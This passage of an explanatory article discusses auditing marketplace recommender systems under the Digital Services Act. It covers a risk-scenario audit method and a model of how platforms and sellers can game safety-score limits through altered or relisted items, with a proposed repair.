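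BEUC reached a similar conclusion about other marketplaces when it analysed their risk assessments in November 2026. Soares reports that the analysis found a significant gap between the risks the companies identified and the effectiveness of their safeguards. BEUC's *Commission's findings on Temu is a first step* describes the problem as widespread on SHEIN, AliExpress and Amazon too. BEUC campaigns for stricter enforcement, and an analysis of written assessments cannot establish what the companies' recommenders do. The documents published so far are better evidence of how platforms describe their risks than of how much their rankings cost buyers.

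### Turning a broad risk into a test

In 2023, Meßmer and Degeling warned that the Digital Services Act gave auditors too little practical guidance. They thought this could encourage "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to make their practices look legitimate. They proposed a four-step method that breaks each broad risk into specific scenarios. They wrote it for social media, but it also suits marketplaces.

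1. **Plan.** The auditor studies the platform and decides whom to involve, such as engineers, lawyers and representatives of the buyers affected.
2. **Define scenarios.** Each scenario names the people affected, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider consequences. One for kettles might be: "Older people who search for a kettle see failure-prone models above equally priced reliable ones, and spend more on replacements."
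3. **Measure.** The auditor develops several possible measurements and chooses the best. For this scenario, matching search positions to warranty claims would be better than asking buyers whether they trust the site.
4. **Evaluate.** The auditor reports the results in enough detail for someone else to reproduce them, and recommends remedies.

This would have exposed the first fault in Temu's assessment, because nobody can measure such a scenario using general facts about e-commerce. It also makes the auditor specify which recommender to test. Meßmer and Degeling count at least six features on YouTube that recommend videos, each with its own team and objectives. A marketplace may also have separate systems for search, the home page and suggestions at checkout, and finding no harm in one does not show that the others are harmless.

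The method's weak point is the choice of scenarios. Auditors cannot test every scenario, and a company that helps plan the audit may prefer those in which it expects to do well. If the auditor above tested only equally priced kettles, the audit would miss buyers who pay 45 for B when A costs 40.

Burnat and Davidson consider the risk-scenario method useful, but argue that much of the auditing literature treats a metric as a simple description of the platform and overlooks the risk of gaming.

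### Meeting a published limit without reducing harm

Regulators are starting to rely on safety metrics. Burnat and Davidson note that Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law, has proposed that platforms collect them when testing recommenders. Ofcom also identifies gaming as a major risk, but it means users manipulating the ranking, whereas Burnat and Davidson consider a platform manipulating the audit.

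In the model, a detector scores every item from 0 (looks harmless) to 1 (looks harmful), and the platform must keep the average score of the items it displays within a published limit. Each harmful item has an equally harmful version with a lower score. For a harmful phone charger, that could be the same charger listed with a better photograph and a tidier description.

| Item | Harmful? | Original score | Altered score |
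|---|---|---|---|
| Four harmless items | No | 0.05 to 0.14 | None |
| Harmful item 1 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Harmful item 2 | Yes | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Harmful item 3 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.12 |

The altered version of item 1 is worth the most to the platform. With a limit of 0.20, the platform can show only that version and pass the audit with an average score of 0.15, even though everything it displays is harmful.

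Burnat and Davidson's repair gives every version of an item the highest score among them, so both versions of item 1 score 0.95. To stay within the limit, the platform can show the item in at most 7.4% of displays if it fills the rest with the most valuable harmless item, which scores 0.14. Giving every version the average score would also remove the advantage of switching between them, but it would lower the score of a version that the detector rated as more dangerous. Burnat and Davidson prove that the highest score is the smallest shared score that doesn't lower any version's score.

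The repair also provides a guarantee:

share of harmful displays ≤ average repaired score / lowest repaired score of any harmful item

In this example, every harmful display adds at least 0.85 to the total score, so if the average score is 0.20, at most 0.20 / 0.85, or 23.5%, of displays can be harmful.

For dangerous goods, that is a very loose guarantee. Certifying that no more than 1% of displays were harmful would require an average score of at most 0.0085. Even the safest-looking harmless item scores 0.05, so no platform could meet that limit with these products. The guarantee fails if the detector misses a hazard. If every version of one harmful item scored 0.05 or less, the formula would permit harmful displays of up to 400%, so it would set no effective limit. A charger with a wiring fault inside its case could be such an item, because no listing would reveal the fault. Burnat and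 Davidson recommend reporting such items separately as uncertified. Someone would have to buy and test the chargers to find the fault.

### One faulty kettle with three listings

Suppose a marketplace must keep the average recorded failure rate of the kettles it recommends at or below 5%. Kettle B, which fails 9% of the time, has been relisted and now has three listings.

| Listing of kettle B | Recorded failure rate | True failure rate |
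|---|---|---|
| Original, on sale for two years | 9% | 9% |
| Second, on sale for three months | 2% | 9% |
| Third, created today | 0% | 9% |

The marketplace can report a failure rate of zero by recommending only the third listing, even though 9% of buyers get a kettle that breaks. If the auditor applies the 9% rate to all three listings, the marketplace can recommend kettle B at most a third of the time and must otherwise recommend kettle A, which has a 3% failure rate.

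A seller may create a new listing to escape bad reviews, and a recommender that penalises recorded failures will then favour that listing without anyone planning it. Adding up the failures from all three listings does not fully solve the problem, because recently sold kettles have had little time to break. The auditor should calculate a one-year failure rate only from kettles sold at least a year ago.

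Soares reports the Commission's preliminary view that Temu often sanctions individual stores, which lets a seller keep trading through another one. An auditor therefore needs to link stores to their owners as well as listings to products.

Mistakes in that matching can undo the repair. If an auditor correctly links 95% of listings, the marketplace could still send all its recommendations to the other 5%. Burnat and Davidson similarly argue that average agreement between people who label content offers little protection if a platform can concentrate on the disputed cases. An auditor should therefore start by checking the listings that buyers see most often. Linking too many products causes the opposite error. If B's maker fixes the heating element, the improved kettle should not inherit the old failure rate, even if its name and photograph are almost unchanged.

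Burnat and Davidson tested their repair on invented items, scores and values, so their results do not show how often real platforms game audits. Their main analysis also assumes a fixed, published set of versions and leaves out new versions of other kinds, false labels, attacks on the detector and sampling error. The first omission matters most for relisting, because sellers can create listings every day. The model can accommodate new versions if the auditor specifies in advance how to recognise them. For example, a rule could add any kettle with the same manufacturer and model number to the group on the day it is listed, although an unbranded copy with new photographs could still escape detection.

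Temu will face a similar problem in choosing its "reliable metrics". If it counted the illegal listings its own moderators found, weaker moderation would improve the figure. A failure rate based on test purchases would be harder to manipulate, provided an outside organisation chose the products at random from those buyers saw and did not announce the purchases beforehand.
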